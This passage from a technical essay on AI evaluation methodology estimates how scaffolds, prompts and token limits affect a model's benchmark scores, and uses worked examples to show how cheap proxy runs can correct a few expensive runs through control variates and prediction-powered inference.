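The changes in average accuracy are more useful for that purpose. Over six multiple-choice benchmarks, the worst word-level change, such as adding typos, lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by an average of 6.5 points and GPT-5's by 9.3. The worst paraphrase lowered Claude's by 0.4 points and GPT-5's by 5.7. The paraphrase results are a better guide to elicitation, since evaluators' prompts rarely contain many typos. But Romanou and colleagues did not test planning advice or other prompts meant to improve performance on long tasks, so their results could easily understate how much a good prompt can raise scores.

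They also ran each prompt only once. The prompt's share is therefore an upper bound, because some answers would have changed if the same prompt had been run again. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* avoids this problem by treating repeats as a separate source of variance.

### Putting the scaffold results on one scale

Most of the apparent disagreement about scaffolds disappears when the results are all expressed as the spread of one model's score on one benchmark. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, the 0.5% covers only the scaffold's average effect over all the models and benchmarks, in which increases and decreases offset each other. On the sycophancy questions, for example, map-reduce lowered Opus's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

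For a single model and benchmark, the scaffold's interactions also count. Its interaction with the benchmark accounts for 1.5% of the variance, its interaction with the model for 0.5%, and the three-way interaction for about 0.8%, which brings the scaffold's total to 3.3%. About 74% of all answers were safe, so individual answers have a variance of roughly 1,940 squared points. The scaffold's share of that is 64 squared points, which is a standard deviation of 8 points.

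| Study | Scaffold's published share | Spread of one model's score across scaffolds (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| *Safety Under Scaffolding* | 0.5% | 8 points |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2.9% | 7 points, after subtracting noise |
| Starace, harder questions | None given | 2 to 9 points, depending on the model |
| *Agent Evaluation Reliability* | 2.0% | 1.24 log-odds |

The last row is in log-odds because that paper fits its model on that scale. Converting it exactly to points would require knowing how difficult each task was, but if scores were near 50%, the spread would be larger than in the other rows.

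How much variance scaffolds explain also depends on the range of scaffolds tested. Zhang and colleagues built a data-collection benchmark whose standard scaffold retries failed requests, removes duplicate records and submits the results. With that scaffold, seven models made identical submissions on one task and all scored 100%. With a minimal scaffold that left those steps to the model, Claude Fable 5 still scored 100% over five runs, but GPT-4o fell to 40% and Llama 3.3 70B to zero. Switching between the two scaffolds therefore produced no variance in Claude Fable 5's score and the largest possible variance in Llama's.

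### Results that apply to a single model

An analysis of elicitation settings keeps the model and the tasks fixed, so the most directly relevant results are those for individual models, such as GPT-4o's four scores on τ-bench or Haiku's three on GAIA. The coefficients for ranking models and the 15.1% share for the choice of benchmark do not apply.

Evaluators cannot calculate each setting's share of the variance even from the results for individual models. If only the scaffold varies, it accounts for all the variance apart from noise, whether it moves the score by 1 point or by 30. To divide the variance, evaluators have to vary the scaffold, the prompt and the sampling settings together on the same model, and none of these studies did.

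Combining figures from separate studies gives a rough guess at the split. A spread of 8 points across scaffolds is a variance of 64, while the three prompts in the joint cyber test gave Model E's Intercode scores a variance of about 6. If one model showed both effects and they did not interact, the scaffold would account for 91% of the variance and the prompt for 9%. But prompts and scaffolds can interact strongly. *Safety Under Scaffolding* tried out a further scaffold and found that the benchmark's restrictive system prompt stopped the scaffold from working properly with GPT-5.2 in all ten cases.

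## How a few expensive runs correct many cheap ones

Suppose that the evaluators in the eight-score example also have a proxy, an easier set of tasks that costs a hundredth as much to run. Its score is

$$g = 70 + 8p + 4s + t$$

while the expensive evaluation's score is still *f* = 40 + 3*p* + 10*s* + *t* + 5*ps*. The proxy's variance is 64 + 16 + 1 = 81. Someone who ran only the proxy would credit the prompt with 79% of the variance and the scaffold with 20%, when the true main effects are 7% and 74%. They would also find no interaction, and would expect the planning prompt to help in the plain scaffold, where it actually lowers the score. Running the proxy more often would only make these wrong answers more precise.

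Yet the two scores tend to rise and fall together. Their covariance is 3 × 8 + 10 × 4 + 1 × 1 = 65, so their correlation across settings is 65/√(135 × 81), or 0.62. A few expensive runs are enough to use that correlation without carrying over the proxy's errors.

### Correcting an average

The method is easiest to follow for an average score. Suppose the evaluators can afford four expensive runs and pick four configurations at random. Three of the four use the planning prompt and three use the full scaffold. Their scores are 57, 59, 41 and 29, which average 46.5, well above the true mean of 40.

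The proxy averages 76 in the same four configurations (81, 83, 65 and 75), but 70 over a large number of runs in random configurations. This draw of four was therefore 6 points too favourable on the proxy, so the evaluators should lower the average of the expensive runs too. Multiplying the 6 points by a weight of 0.80 gives a correction of 4.8 points, which lowers the estimate from 46.5 to 41.7.

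Statisticians call a quantity used in this way a control variate. With *n* expensive runs, and *m* proxy runs that include the same *n* configurations, the corrected mean is

$$\hat\mu = \bar f_n + \alpha\,(\bar g_m - \bar g_n)$$

where *α* is the weight. The second term is the correction term. The proxy's scores are 30 points too high on average, but this does no harm because the error appears in both proxy averages and cancels.

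Peherstorfer, Willcox and Gunzburger (2018), in *Survey of Multifidelity Methods in Uncertainty Propagation, Inference, and Optimization*, give the variance of this estimate. If *σ_f* and *σ_g* are the standard deviations of the two scores and *ρ* is their correlation, it is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\sigma_f^2}{n} + \left(\frac{1}{n}-\frac{1}{m}\right)\left(\alpha^2\sigma_g^2 - 2\alpha\rho\sigma_f\sigma_g\right)$$

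The last bracket is smallest when *α* = *ρσ_f*/*σ_g*, which is the covariance divided by the proxy's variance. In the example this is 65/81 = 0.80. Substituting the best weight gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = \sigma_f^2\left[\frac{1-\rho^2}{n} + \frac{\rho^2}{m}\right]$$

Cheap runs can reduce only the fraction of the variance that the proxy shares with the expensive score. That fraction is *ρ²*, the square of their correlation, or 39% at a correlation of 0.62. Reducing the other 61% requires additional expensive runs.

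### Dividing the budget

If an expensive run costs *c_f* and a proxy run costs *c_g*, the total cost is *nc_f* + *mc_g*. For a fixed budget *B*, the variance is lowest when

$$\frac{m}{n} = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}\sqrt{\frac{c_f}{c_g}}, \qquad n = \frac{B}{c_f + (m/n)\,c_g}$$

Even with a good proxy, evaluators should spend most of their budget on expensive runs. Suppose they have $16,300, enough for 100 expensive runs at $163 each, and a proxy run costs $1.63. If the proxy's correlation with the expensive evaluation is 0.9, they should buy about 83 expensive runs and 1,712 proxy runs. If it is 0.6, they should buy about 93 expensive runs and 698 proxy runs.

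Compared with spending the whole budget on expensive runs, the variance changes by a factor of

$$\left(\sqrt{1-\rho^2} + \rho\sqrt{c_g/c_f}\right)^2$$

The table inverts this factor to show how many times smaller the variance becomes.

| Correlation | Free proxy | Proxy at 1% of the cost | Proxy at 10% of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| 0.6 | 1.56 | 1.35 | 1.02 |
| 0.3 | 1.10 | 1.03 | No gain |

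A 3.6-fold reduction in variance makes the standard error 1.9 times smaller. At a correlation of 0.3, the same effort makes it less than 2% smaller. The proxy in the example gives a 1.40-fold reduction.

Setting the factor to 1 gives the lowest correlation at which a proxy is worth using. It is 0.20 for a proxy that costs 1% as much as an expensive run, 0.57 for one that costs 10% and 0.94 for one that costs 50%. Evaluators therefore need to know a proxy's cost as well as its correlation with the expensive score.

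Evaluators can combine several proxies. Suppose one has a correlation of 0.9 with the expensive evaluation and costs 10% as much, while another has a correlation of 0.6 and costs 0.1% as much. Used alone, the first reduces the variance 1.9-fold and the second 1.5-fold. By Peherstorfer and colleagues' general formula, using both reduces it 2.2-fold, because runs of the cheaper proxy replace some runs of the other. According to the survey, a proxy's value depends on which others are in use, so evaluators cannot choose a set by ranking the candidates one by one.

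### Correcting the Sobol' estimates

Qian, Peherstorfer and colleagues (2018) extended the method in *Multifidelity Monte Carlo Estimation of Variance and Sensitivity Indices*. They apply the same correction to the total variance and to the numerators of both Sobol' indices:

$$\hat V^{\text{corr}} = \hat V^{f}_{n} + \alpha\left(\hat V^{g}_{m} - \hat V^{g}_{n}\right)$$

$$\hat V_i^{\text{corr}} = \hat V^{f}_{i,n} + \alpha\left(\hat V^{g}_{i,m} - \hat V^{g}_{i,n}\right)$$

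$$\hat V_{T_i}^{\text{corr}} = \hat V^{f}_{T_i,n} + \alpha\left(\hat V^{g}_{T_i,m} - \hat V^{g}_{T_i,n}\right)$$

Each term on the right is an ordinary pick-freeze estimate, and its superscript shows which evaluation produced the scores. *n* and *m* now count rows of the pick-freeze samples, and each row takes *d* + 2 runs. With four settings, a row takes six runs, so the $16,300 budget at a correlation of 0.9 buys only about 14 expensive rows and 285 proxy rows.

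The corrected numerators are unbiased even though the proxy gives the wrong shares. For the scaffold's main effect, the proxy's estimate averages 16 whether evaluators calculate it from *n* rows or from *m*, so the difference between the two estimates averages zero, as does any fixed multiple of it. Adding that multiple to the estimate from the expensive runs therefore keeps the average at the true value, 100. A bad weight makes the result more variable but does not shift its average.

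This argument requires unbiased estimators such as Owen's. The simpler estimator mentioned earlier is too low on average by the total variance divided by the number of rows. With 10 expensive rows and 1,000 proxy rows, the two proxy estimates would be too low by 8.1 and 0.08, so their difference would average about 8 instead of zero.

Some bias returns when the evaluators divide each numerator by the estimated total variance to get an index, because the ratio of two unbiased estimates is usually biased. Suppose the scaffold's numerator is exactly 100, but the estimate of the total variance is equally likely to be 108 or 162. The variance estimate averages 135, which is the true value, but the index is either 92.6% or 61.7%. The average index is therefore 77.2%, while the true index is 74.1%.

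Estimating the weight from the same runs adds a second bias. The weight and the gap between the two proxy averages both depend on the same few configurations, so their errors can be related and their product may not average zero. *Global Sensitivity Analysis with Multifidelity Monte Carlo and Polynomial Chaos Expansion* (Schäfer, Schiavazzi and colleagues, 2024) estimates the correlations and standard deviations from a pilot run, a small set of randomly chosen configurations. If the pilot runs are left out of the final estimate, the weight doesn't depend on the remaining runs and this bias disappears. Setting runs aside is expensive when each costs $163, so evaluators can instead split the runs in half and use each half to set the weight for the other.

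The correction can also produce impossible negative values. An ordinary total-effect estimate is an average of squares, so it cannot be negative, but a corrected one subtracts a proxy estimate and can fall below zero when the true effect is small.

### A different correlation for each index

For an average, the correlation between scores determines the gain. Each of the other estimates averages something else, and the proxy has to track that instead. The total variance depends on squared distances from the mean, main effects on products of two scores that share a setting, and total effects on squared changes when one setting is swapped. For the example, the correlations come out as follows, with the gains for a proxy at 1% of the cost:

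| Quantity | Correlation | Reduction in variance |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.62 | 1.40-fold |
| Total variance | 0.50 | 1.20-fold |
| Prompt, main effect | 0.49 | 1.18-fold |
| Scaffold, main effect | 0.56 | 1.27-fold |
| Temperature, main effect | 0.39 | 1.08-fold |
| Prompt, total effect | 0.63 | 1.41-fold |
| Scaffold, total effect | 0.66 | 1.50-fold |
| Temperature, total effect | 1.00 | 100-fold |

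Temperature shows how much these can differ. Raising it adds 2 points to both scores in every configuration, so the proxy reproduces the squared changes perfectly. But the main-effect calculation multiplies whole scores, which depend far more on the prompt and scaffold than on temperature. Its correlation is roughly the square of the correlation between scores, 0.62² = 0.39. The same is true of other settings that have little effect on scores, so a proxy with a score correlation of 0.7 would have a correlation of only about 0.5 for their main effects.

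The gains in the table assume that each quantity has its own best weight and division of the budget, but in practice one set of runs has to be used to estimate them all. Schäfer and colleagues choose both the weight and the division to suit the mean, and report that this has proved robust for variances and sensitivity indices. The best weight is 0.80 for the mean and 1.64 for the prompt's main effect. If proxy runs used none of the budget, using 0.80 for both would still achieve about three-quarters of the possible reduction in the variance of the estimated prompt effect. Separate weights require no extra runs, but each additional weight has to be estimated from a small pilot.

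### What run noise does to the gain

All of these correlations assume that repeated runs give identical scores. With 40 equally difficult tasks and one attempt at each, the expensive scores have a true variance of 135 and a noise variance of 56.6. A proxy cannot predict luck in somebody else's runs. Even one that tracked the true scores perfectly and had no noise of its own would reach a correlation of only

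$$\sqrt{\frac{135}{135+56.6}} = 0.84$$

At 1% of the cost, the largest possible reduction in the variance of the mean is then about 2.5-fold.

Noise in the proxy lowers the correlation further. If the proxy also has 40 equally difficult tasks, its average noise variance is about 50, and the correlation in the example falls from 0.62 to 0.41. The gain for the mean shrinks from 1.40-fold to 1.10-fold. For the scaffold's main effect, the correlation falls from 0.56 to 0.19, just below the break-even value of 0.20. For temperature's total effect, the correlation falls from perfect to almost zero, because the squared changes now consist mostly of noise.

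More tasks or more repeats raise the limit. With ten runs per task it is 0.98, although each expensive score then costs ten times as much. The evaluators must still subtract the expensive evaluation's noise from its total effects. They do not need to do this for the proxy if every proxy score comes from the same number of repeats, because the noise then adds the same amount to both of the proxy's estimates and cancels.

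A proxy can exceed the limit if it shares some of the expensive run's chance error. *Multifidelity variance reduction for pick-freeze Sobol index estimation* (Janon, 2018) prices a financial option by averaging 10,000 simulated price paths, and uses the first 5,000 of those paths as the proxy. Every expensive run therefore includes a proxy run without extra computation, and the two results share much of their chance error. An agent's transcript can also provide a proxy this way if it shows what the agent had achieved by a lower token limit.

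### Tests on known functions and engineering models

Qian and colleagues tried their estimators on two problems. The first was the Ishigami function, a standard test for which mathematicians can calculate the indices exactly:

$$f = \sin x_1 + a\sin^2 x_2 + b\,x_3^4 \sin x_1$$

The third input has no main effect, because sin *x*₁ averages zero, but it has a total effect through its interaction with the first. The second problem was a simulation of burning hydrogen, in which fuel flows, spreads and reacts. Across the two problems, the corrected estimates reached a given accuracy up to ten times faster than the expensive model alone. They also gave a clear ranking of the inputs in cases where the expensive model alone could not at the same budget.

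The correction is needed even when the proxy is close. A correlation of 0.95 leaves 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, of the variance unexplained, so a proxy could completely miss an input with a total effect of 9% and still have a correlation of at least 0.95.

The correction may help less with small total effects, which evaluators use to find settings they can safely stop varying. Large movements in a score determine the proxy's overall correlation with it, so a proxy can correlate well and still get the small movements wrong. When there is no run noise, the ordinary estimator is also already precise for small effects, which leaves less for the correction to improve.

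Schäfer and colleagues applied the method to blood flow in the carotid artery, with the vessel's diameter, wall thickness and stiffness as inputs. They corrected fast one-dimensional and zero-dimensional models with a small number of three-dimensional simulations. Two-model and three-model versions ranked the inputs consistently, with less variance than three-dimensional simulations alone on the same computing budget.

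Janon's option-pricing test is less encouraging than its reported saving suggests. Janon corrects the finished index instead of its parts, adding the average gap between the original model's index and the proxy's index to the proxy's index with a weight of 1. The proxy takes half as much computation as the original model, and the reported saving is over 50% for a 95% confidence interval. But the formula for dividing the permitted error between the two terms makes their risks add up to 95% instead of 5%. With the right total, Janon's own estimates imply that the corrected method would take about four and a half times as much computation as the original model alone. Part of that comes from a cautious way of combining the two errors, but a proxy that takes half the computation would make a saving difficult anyway.

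### Prediction-powered inference

AI researchers are more likely to know this idea as prediction-powered inference. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, consider a scientist with a few trusted measurements *Y* and a machine-learning system that can predict the measurement for any item. The estimate of the average is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(X_i) - Y_i\big)$$

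Here *f* is the prediction, the first sum covers the many unmeasured items, and the second is the average prediction error on the measured ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues call this error the rectifier, and note that survey statisticians already used the same formula under the name "difference estimator". A 95% confidence interval extends either side of the estimate by

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat\sigma^2_{f-Y}}{n} + \frac{\hat\sigma^2_{f}}{N}}$$

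This is a control variate with a weight of 1. In the example, if proxy runs were free, it would reduce the variance per expensive run from 135 to 86, close to the 83 from the best weight. But as Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) explain in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, the original method has a higher variance than the trusted measurements alone when the predictions' variance is more than twice their covariance with the truth. If all of the proxy's effects were twice as large, giving 70 + 16*p* + 8*s* + 2*t*, the correlation would still be 0.62, but the variance with a weight of 1 would rise to 199. A later version, PPI++, therefore tunes the weight. The best weight here is 0.40, which brings the variance back to 83.

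Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, prove that stretching or shifting the predictions cannot improve on a well-chosen weight in large samples. Learning a curved relationship can help, for example when a proxy saturates near 100% while the expensive score keeps rising. Evaluators could learn that curve from other models or task sets, then apply it before the correction. Emmenegger and colleagues did something similar with GPT-5 mini and human ratings of whether a chatbot's answers about the 2024 US election changed with the information it had about the user. Pooling information across comparisons narrowed the confidence intervals when human ratings were scarce.

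With few trusted measurements, using the proxy with a tuned weight can be worse than ignoring the proxy. Song and colleagues cite a result by Mani and colleagues that, for normally distributed data, PPI++ helps only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(*n* − 2), where *n* is the number of trusted measurements. With five trusted measurements the threshold is 0.58, which the proxy in the example would barely exceed, and with 20 it is 0.24.

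Most uses of this method in AI evaluation sample questions or conversations. According to *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026), the predictions have included a language model's grades, a classifier's estimate of whether an answer is correct, and other models' results on the same questions. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) extends the method to any pair of cheap and expensive raters, including the same system run with less reasoning and with more. It also describes how to choose which items to send to the expensive rater, which helps most when the cheap rater's errors are much larger on some items than on others.

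For Sobol' indices, the sampled unit would be a pick-freeze row instead of a question. A total-effect variance is the average of (*aⱼ* − *cⱼ*)²/2 over rows, so the squared difference from the proxy can serve as the prediction and the one from the expensive runs as the trusted measurement. The same conditions then apply, and Song and colleagues list two that evaluators could easily break.

First, the measured and unmeasured items must come from the same population. Suppose an evaluator saves the expensive runs for the full scaffold, where scores are most alarming. The expensive average there is 50 and the proxy average is 74, so the correction gives 50 + 0.80 × (70 − 74) = 46.8, but the true mean is 40. More runs on the full scaffold would not remove this error. Evaluators can favour some configurations if they know the probability of choosing each one and weight the results to match, but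 every configuration needs some chance of selection.

The other condition is that the predictions must not come from the data used to correct them. Song and colleagues found that breaking this rule with housing data made the confidence intervals too narrow. An evaluator would have a milder version of this problem if they tried ten proxies on the same 15 expensive runs and kept the one with the highest correlation.

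### Correcting the model instead of the estimate

Engineers also use expensive runs to build a better proxy. They fit an emulator, usually called a surrogate in this literature, and calculate sensitivity indices from its predictions. Le Gratiet, Cannamela and Iooss (2018), in *A Bayesian approach for global sensitivity analysis of (multi-fidelity) computer codes*, use co-kriging, which usually treats the expensive output as a multiple of the cheap output plus a smooth discrepancy. The multiple and the discrepancy are both estimated from the runs. Because the fitted model is a probability distribution over possible functions, Le Gratiet and colleagues can draw many functions from it and calculate the indices for each. The spread of the results reflects both uncertainty about the function and chance error in calculating the indices.

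A surrogate gets more from each expensive run because the run also informs predictions for nearby configurations. Schäfer and colleagues found that a polynomial surrogate needed less computation than the corrected pick-freeze estimates when the output varied smoothly with the inputs. However, a surrogate's errors may not average out. Janon, Nodet and Prieur (2011) point out in *Confidence intervals for sensitivity indices using reduced-basis metamodels* that, as the number of surrogate runs grows, the estimate converges to the surrogate's own sensitivity index, not the true one.

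In the example, the gap between the expensive score and the proxy is

$$f - g = -30 - 5p + 6s + 5ps$$

An evaluator who assumed that each setting contributes separately to this gap would leave out the last term. The repaired proxy would then be 40 + 3*p* + 10*s* + *t*, with a variance of 110. The scaffold would account for 91% of that variance and the prompt for 8%. The prompt's total effect would also be estimated at 8%, although it is really 25%. The repaired proxy would have a correlation of 0.90 with the expensive score, and more proxy runs would never reveal the missing interaction.

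Janon and colleagues avoided this problem by using a surrogate with a proven bound on its error. They combined that bound with the sampling error in one confidence interval and still cut computing time almost sixfold. The bound comes from the equations that the original simulation solves, and nothing comparable exists for a language model agent. Co-kriging's uncertainty estimates instead depend on assumptions about smoothness, which make sense for a token limit but not for a choice among three named scaffolds.

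Evaluators can combine the two approaches by fitting a surrogate to some of the expensive runs, then treating it as one more proxy and correcting its estimates with the remaining runs. A wrong assumption about the gap would then reduce precision without biasing the numerators.

### Weak proxies and wrong targets

A weak proxy wastes money. Suppose the evaluators expect a correlation of 0.9 and buy the 83 expensive runs and 1,712 proxy runs that suit that correlation, but it is actually 0.3. If they notice and adjust the weight, the variance of the mean is 10% higher than if they had spent the whole budget on expensive runs. If they keep the original weight, it is 52% higher. In both cases the estimate is still right on average and, with enough runs, a correctly calculated confidence interval is wide enough to reflect the lost precision. The evaluators can also measure the correlation from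 the paired runs and drop a poor proxy after the pilot.

The correction cannot repair an expensive evaluation that measures the wrong thing. Suppose that the full scaffold has a fault that cuts off long attacks, which the model attempts only with the planning prompt. The two best configurations then score 37 and 39 instead of 57 and 59. The scores fit the formula 35 − 2*p* + 5*s* + *t*, so the interaction disappears and the terse prompt appears to be better in both scaffolds. The scaffold's share is 83%, the prompt's is 13%, and the highest score is 43. A proxy without the fault would not help, because the method treats every disagreement as the proxy's error. With enough runs, the evaluators would get a narrow confidence interval around the wrong shares.

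Emmenegger and colleagues call their trusted measurements "ground truth" in the sense that they define the target, and don't claim that they are free of error. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, the real target is what a skilled attacker could do with the model, and even the score from the expensive runs only approximates it. If the token limit in those runs is far below what an attacker would pay for, the corrected shares describe the model under that low limit.

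Missing results cause a related problem. If expensive runs crash more often in configurations where the model attempts something ambitious, the surviving runs are no longer a random sample. Song and colleagues show that when the chance of losing a result depends on the result itself, every method they tested is biased, including one that uses only the trusted measurements. Evaluators can't detect either problem from the correlation between the two evaluations, which may even be high if both share the same fault. They have to look for these faults in the transcripts and crash logs.

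## Proxies that shorten the same evaluation

The simplest way to get a proxy is to cut down the expensive evaluation by running fewer tasks, stopping runs early, lowering the token limit or substituting a cheaper model. The correction works well only if the proxy's scores rise and fall with the full scores when one model's settings change. Most published correlations instead measure whether a proxy ranks different models or agents correctly.

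### Correlation across models and across settings

A proxy can rank models perfectly and still carry no information about how settings affect scores. This invented example gives scores for three models on a full evaluation and a proxy, in four configurations. Each cell lists the full score, then the proxy score.

| Prompt | Scaffold | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terse | Plain | 15, 15 | 45, 45 | 75, 75 |
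| Planning | Plain | 15, 25 | 45, 55 | 75, 85 |
| Terse | Full | 25, 15 | 55, 45 | 85, 75 |
| Planning | Full | 25, 25 | 55, 55 | 85, 85 |

In every row, the models are 30 points apart on both tests, so the correlation across models is 1. For any one model, the correlation across settings is zero. Model A's full scores are 15, 15, 25 and 25, which depend only on the scaffold. Its proxy scores are 15, 25, 15 and 25, which depend only on the prompt.

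Pooling all 12 pairs gives a correlation of 0.96, because the gaps between models are much larger than the changes due to settings. An evaluator who trusted that figure might run the proxy hundreds of times and learn nothing about why model A's score changes.

### Proxy scores inside a full run

Fewer tasks, early stopping and smaller token limits have one advantage over a cheaper model. A full run already contains the shorter one, so evaluators who have run all 50 tasks can read off the score on any 20 of them. The paired proxy scores therefore cost nothing, and the total cost falls from *nc_f* + *mc_g* to *nc_f* + (*m* − *n*)*c_g*. If *r* is the proxy's cost as a fraction of a full run's, the best division of the budget multiplies the variance of the mean score by

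$$\left(\sqrt{(1-r)(1-\rho^2)} + \rho\sqrt{r}\right)^2$$

compared with spending everything on full runs. This holds when *ρ²* is greater than *r*. Otherwise extra proxy runs are a waste of money.

| Proxy's cost | Break-even correlation, separate runs | Break-even correlation, proxy inside full run | Reduction in variance at a correlation of 0.9, proxy inside full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.57 | 0.32 | 2.1-fold |
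| 42% | 0.91 | 0.65 | 1.2-fold |
| 70% | 0.98 | 0.84 | 1.02-fold |

The two scores also share random noise, which raises their correlation. Suppose the proxy is a random 10 of the 40 tasks in the earlier noise example, and the settings affect every task equally. The correlation is then 0.73 when the proxy is part of the full run, compared with 0.51 when the two are run separately. Even at 0.73, the variance falls by a factor of only 1.09, because the proxy still costs a quarter as much as the full evaluation.

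### Fewer tasks

Ndzomga tested how well a subset of tasks predicts results on eight agent benchmarks, with 33 scaffolds and over 70 model configurations. Ndzomga recommends keeping only the tasks with a past success rate between 30% and 70%, because a task reveals most about an agent's ability when success and failure are equally likely. On seven of the benchmarks, this removed between 44% and 70% of the tasks. For the 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, it left 21 tasks, or 42% of the cost.

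The predictions ranked the agents in nearly the same order as the full results, with rank correlations between 0.90 and 0.96 in every type of test. Predictions of the scores themselves were much less reliable. R-squared, the share of the variance in full scores that the predictions account for, was 0.90 when the earlier data could include the agent's scaffold and 0.65 when the scaffold was new. Those figures are for the best selection method on each benchmark, and the averages over all methods are 0.74 and 0.50. On Online Mind2Web, R-squared was negative for new scaffolds, meaning that giving every agent the average score would have been more accurate, but the rank correlation was still above 0.90.

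Ndzomga recommends the method for leaderboards, where correct ranks are enough. Variance shares depend on squared score differences, so two sets of scores can have the same order but very different shares. The eight scores in the running example, from lowest to highest, are 27, 29, 31, 33, 41, 43, 57 and 59. Suppose a proxy gives the same configurations 10, 12, 38, 40, 42, 44, 46 and 48. The rank correlation is 1, but the prompt's total-effect index rises from 25% to 50%, and the planning prompt appears to lower the average score by 12 points when it actually raises it by 6.

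The drop on new scaffolds is a particular concern because it suggests that the relationship between the subset's score and the full score changes with the scaffold, which is one of the settings being studied. Still, an R-squared of 0.65 doesn't give the correlation that an evaluator needs. It could understate that correlation, since a prediction that is 10 points too high for every configuration lowers R-squared but does no harm after correction. It could also overstate it, since the agents ran on different models and some of the agreement comes from strong models doing well on any set of tasks.

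A subset works worst when a setting mainly affects the tasks left out. Ndzomga's filter drops the hardest tasks, which for most purposes are just noise. In a cyber evaluation, they may be the tasks that matter most, and a higher token limit probably helps more on them than on easy ones. The 8% of AISI's tasks that needed more than 10 million tokens could easily all fall outside the subset, and the proxy would then show no effect of the token limit. The full runs would correct this on average, but the proxy runs would not make the corrected estimate any more precise.

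Choosing the tasks also requires data. Ndzomga estimates that five to ten agents must first run the full benchmark, or about fifteen for stable results. A leaderboard can spread that work over many later agents. An institute with a new private test and only one model to examine can't, although it may have results from older models. If the new model is much stronger than those, it may pass all the tasks that were of middling difficulty for them.

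### Runs stopped early

*EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shortens agent evaluations by predicting the result of a run before it finishes. For example, an agent that has tried the same failing command twenty times will probably not solve the task. One classifier is trained to predict success and another to predict failure. Their inputs include counts of each type of action, repeated steps, error messages and the text of the commands so far. Where a benchmark publishes its solutions, the inputs also include the overlap between the agent's work and the right answer. After each step, the software stops the run if either classifier is confident enough, and records the prediction as the result.

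On SWE-bench Verified, the researchers removed 26% of the steps and about 30% of the tokens, and agents' scores changed by 1.1 percentage points on average. The rank correlation with the full results was 0.991 over 16 agents. All 16 used the same scaffold with different language models, so the correlation is across models with no variation in settings. The classifiers for each agent were trained on the other 15 agents' runs, from a pool of 7,805 completed runs on the same tasks.

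Results on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, are more relevant because the 37 agents tested there combined several models and scaffolds. At the thresholds that Shi and colleagues recommend, predictions of success were right 83% of the time when the training data excluded the agent's model, and 69% when it excluded the scaffold. The saving in steps fell from 25% to 18%. The researchers attribute this to the classifiers' dependence on the rhythm of a run, such as how actions and feedback alternate, which the scaffold sets.

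With Claude Opus 4.5 excluded from training, early stopping lowered its score by 3.6 points in Terminus-2, 1.2 in Claude Code and 4.6 in OpenHands. All three errors are in the same direction because this test used only the failure classifier, which can turn a success into a failure but not the reverse. Without correction, a comparison of OpenHands with Claude Code would be wrong by 3.4 points. The errors have a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, which is small compared with the 8-point spread across scaffolds in *Safety Under Scaffolding* but larger than the effect of temperature in the running example, which moves the score by 1 point either side of the mean.

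Some settings would change the signs the classifiers rely on. A planning prompt might make an agent read for longer before acting, and a scaffold that retries failed steps produces repeated actions even in successful runs. Early stopping could wrongly count both kinds of run as failures. It would also miss the effect of any setting that helps an agent recover late in a run, because the run would already have ended.

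In capture-the-flag tasks, most of the saving would have to come from failures, since a successful run ends as soon as the agent submits the flag. In the baseline runs of the joint cyber test, Seah and colleagues counted an average of 133 messages in failed attempts and 28 in successful ones. But at the 95% confidence threshold that Shi and colleagues used for SWE-bench, a proxy run would cost about 70% as much as a full run, and the table above shows that a saving of this size is barely worthwhile. Lowering the threshold to 75% removes 63% of the steps and moves the average agent's score by 4.1 points. A new cyber suite would also lack thousands of completed runs for training the classifiers. Evaluators could use some of their own full runs, but they would have to leave those runs out of the correction.

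### Smaller token limits

Token limits are the cheapest setting to study, because evaluators can often work out the scores at lower limits from runs they already have. Seah and colleagues did this in the joint cyber test for limits from 10,000 to 5 million tokens. If attempt *j* used *tⱼ* tokens, and *yⱼ* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the score at limit *L* over *R* attempts is

$$\text{score}(L) = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{j=1}^{R} y_j \,\mathbf{1}[t_j \le L]$$

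where the last factor is 1 if the attempt stayed within the limit and 0 if it did not.

This replay is accurate if the agent would have behaved the same way under the lower limit until it ran out of tokens. If so, evaluators need to run each configuration only at the highest limit. The earlier grid of 108 configurations had three token limits, so they would need to run only 36. Those 36 would still cost the $90,000 estimated earlier, but the other 72 would be free. The replayed scores at different limits come from the same attempts, so most of their run noise cancels when evaluators compare them. Evaluators should therefore subtract less noise from the token limit's total effect than from the other settings' total effects.

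Replay also makes a low token limit a convenient proxy. Evaluators can run many configurations with a low limit and a few with the full one, and the full runs supply the paired scores. On Intercode, the easier task set, Model F had already passed 50% with 125,000 tokens, a twentieth of the normal limit. The saving would be less than twentyfold because many attempts finish long before they reach the limit.

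A low limit hides the effect of any setting that matters only late in a run. Suppose the planning prompt adds 6 points from the start, and a tool that compresses the model's history adds 20 points once the model's memory is full. With neither, the prompt alone, the tool alone and both, the model scores 30, 36, 50 and 56 at the full limit, and 20, 26, 20 and 26 at a limit that ends runs before the memory fills up. Compression accounts for 92% of the variance at the full limit and none at the low one. The correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.29, just below the break-even value of 0.32 for a proxy that costs a tenth as much as a full run.

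#### Agents that know their limit

Replay fails if the agent is told its token limit and plans around it. With a limit of 5 million tokens, an agent might spend the first million exploring, while with a limit of 1 million it might immediately try the attack most likely to work. Counting what the agent had finished 1 million tokens into the longer run would then underestimate what it can do with the lower limit.

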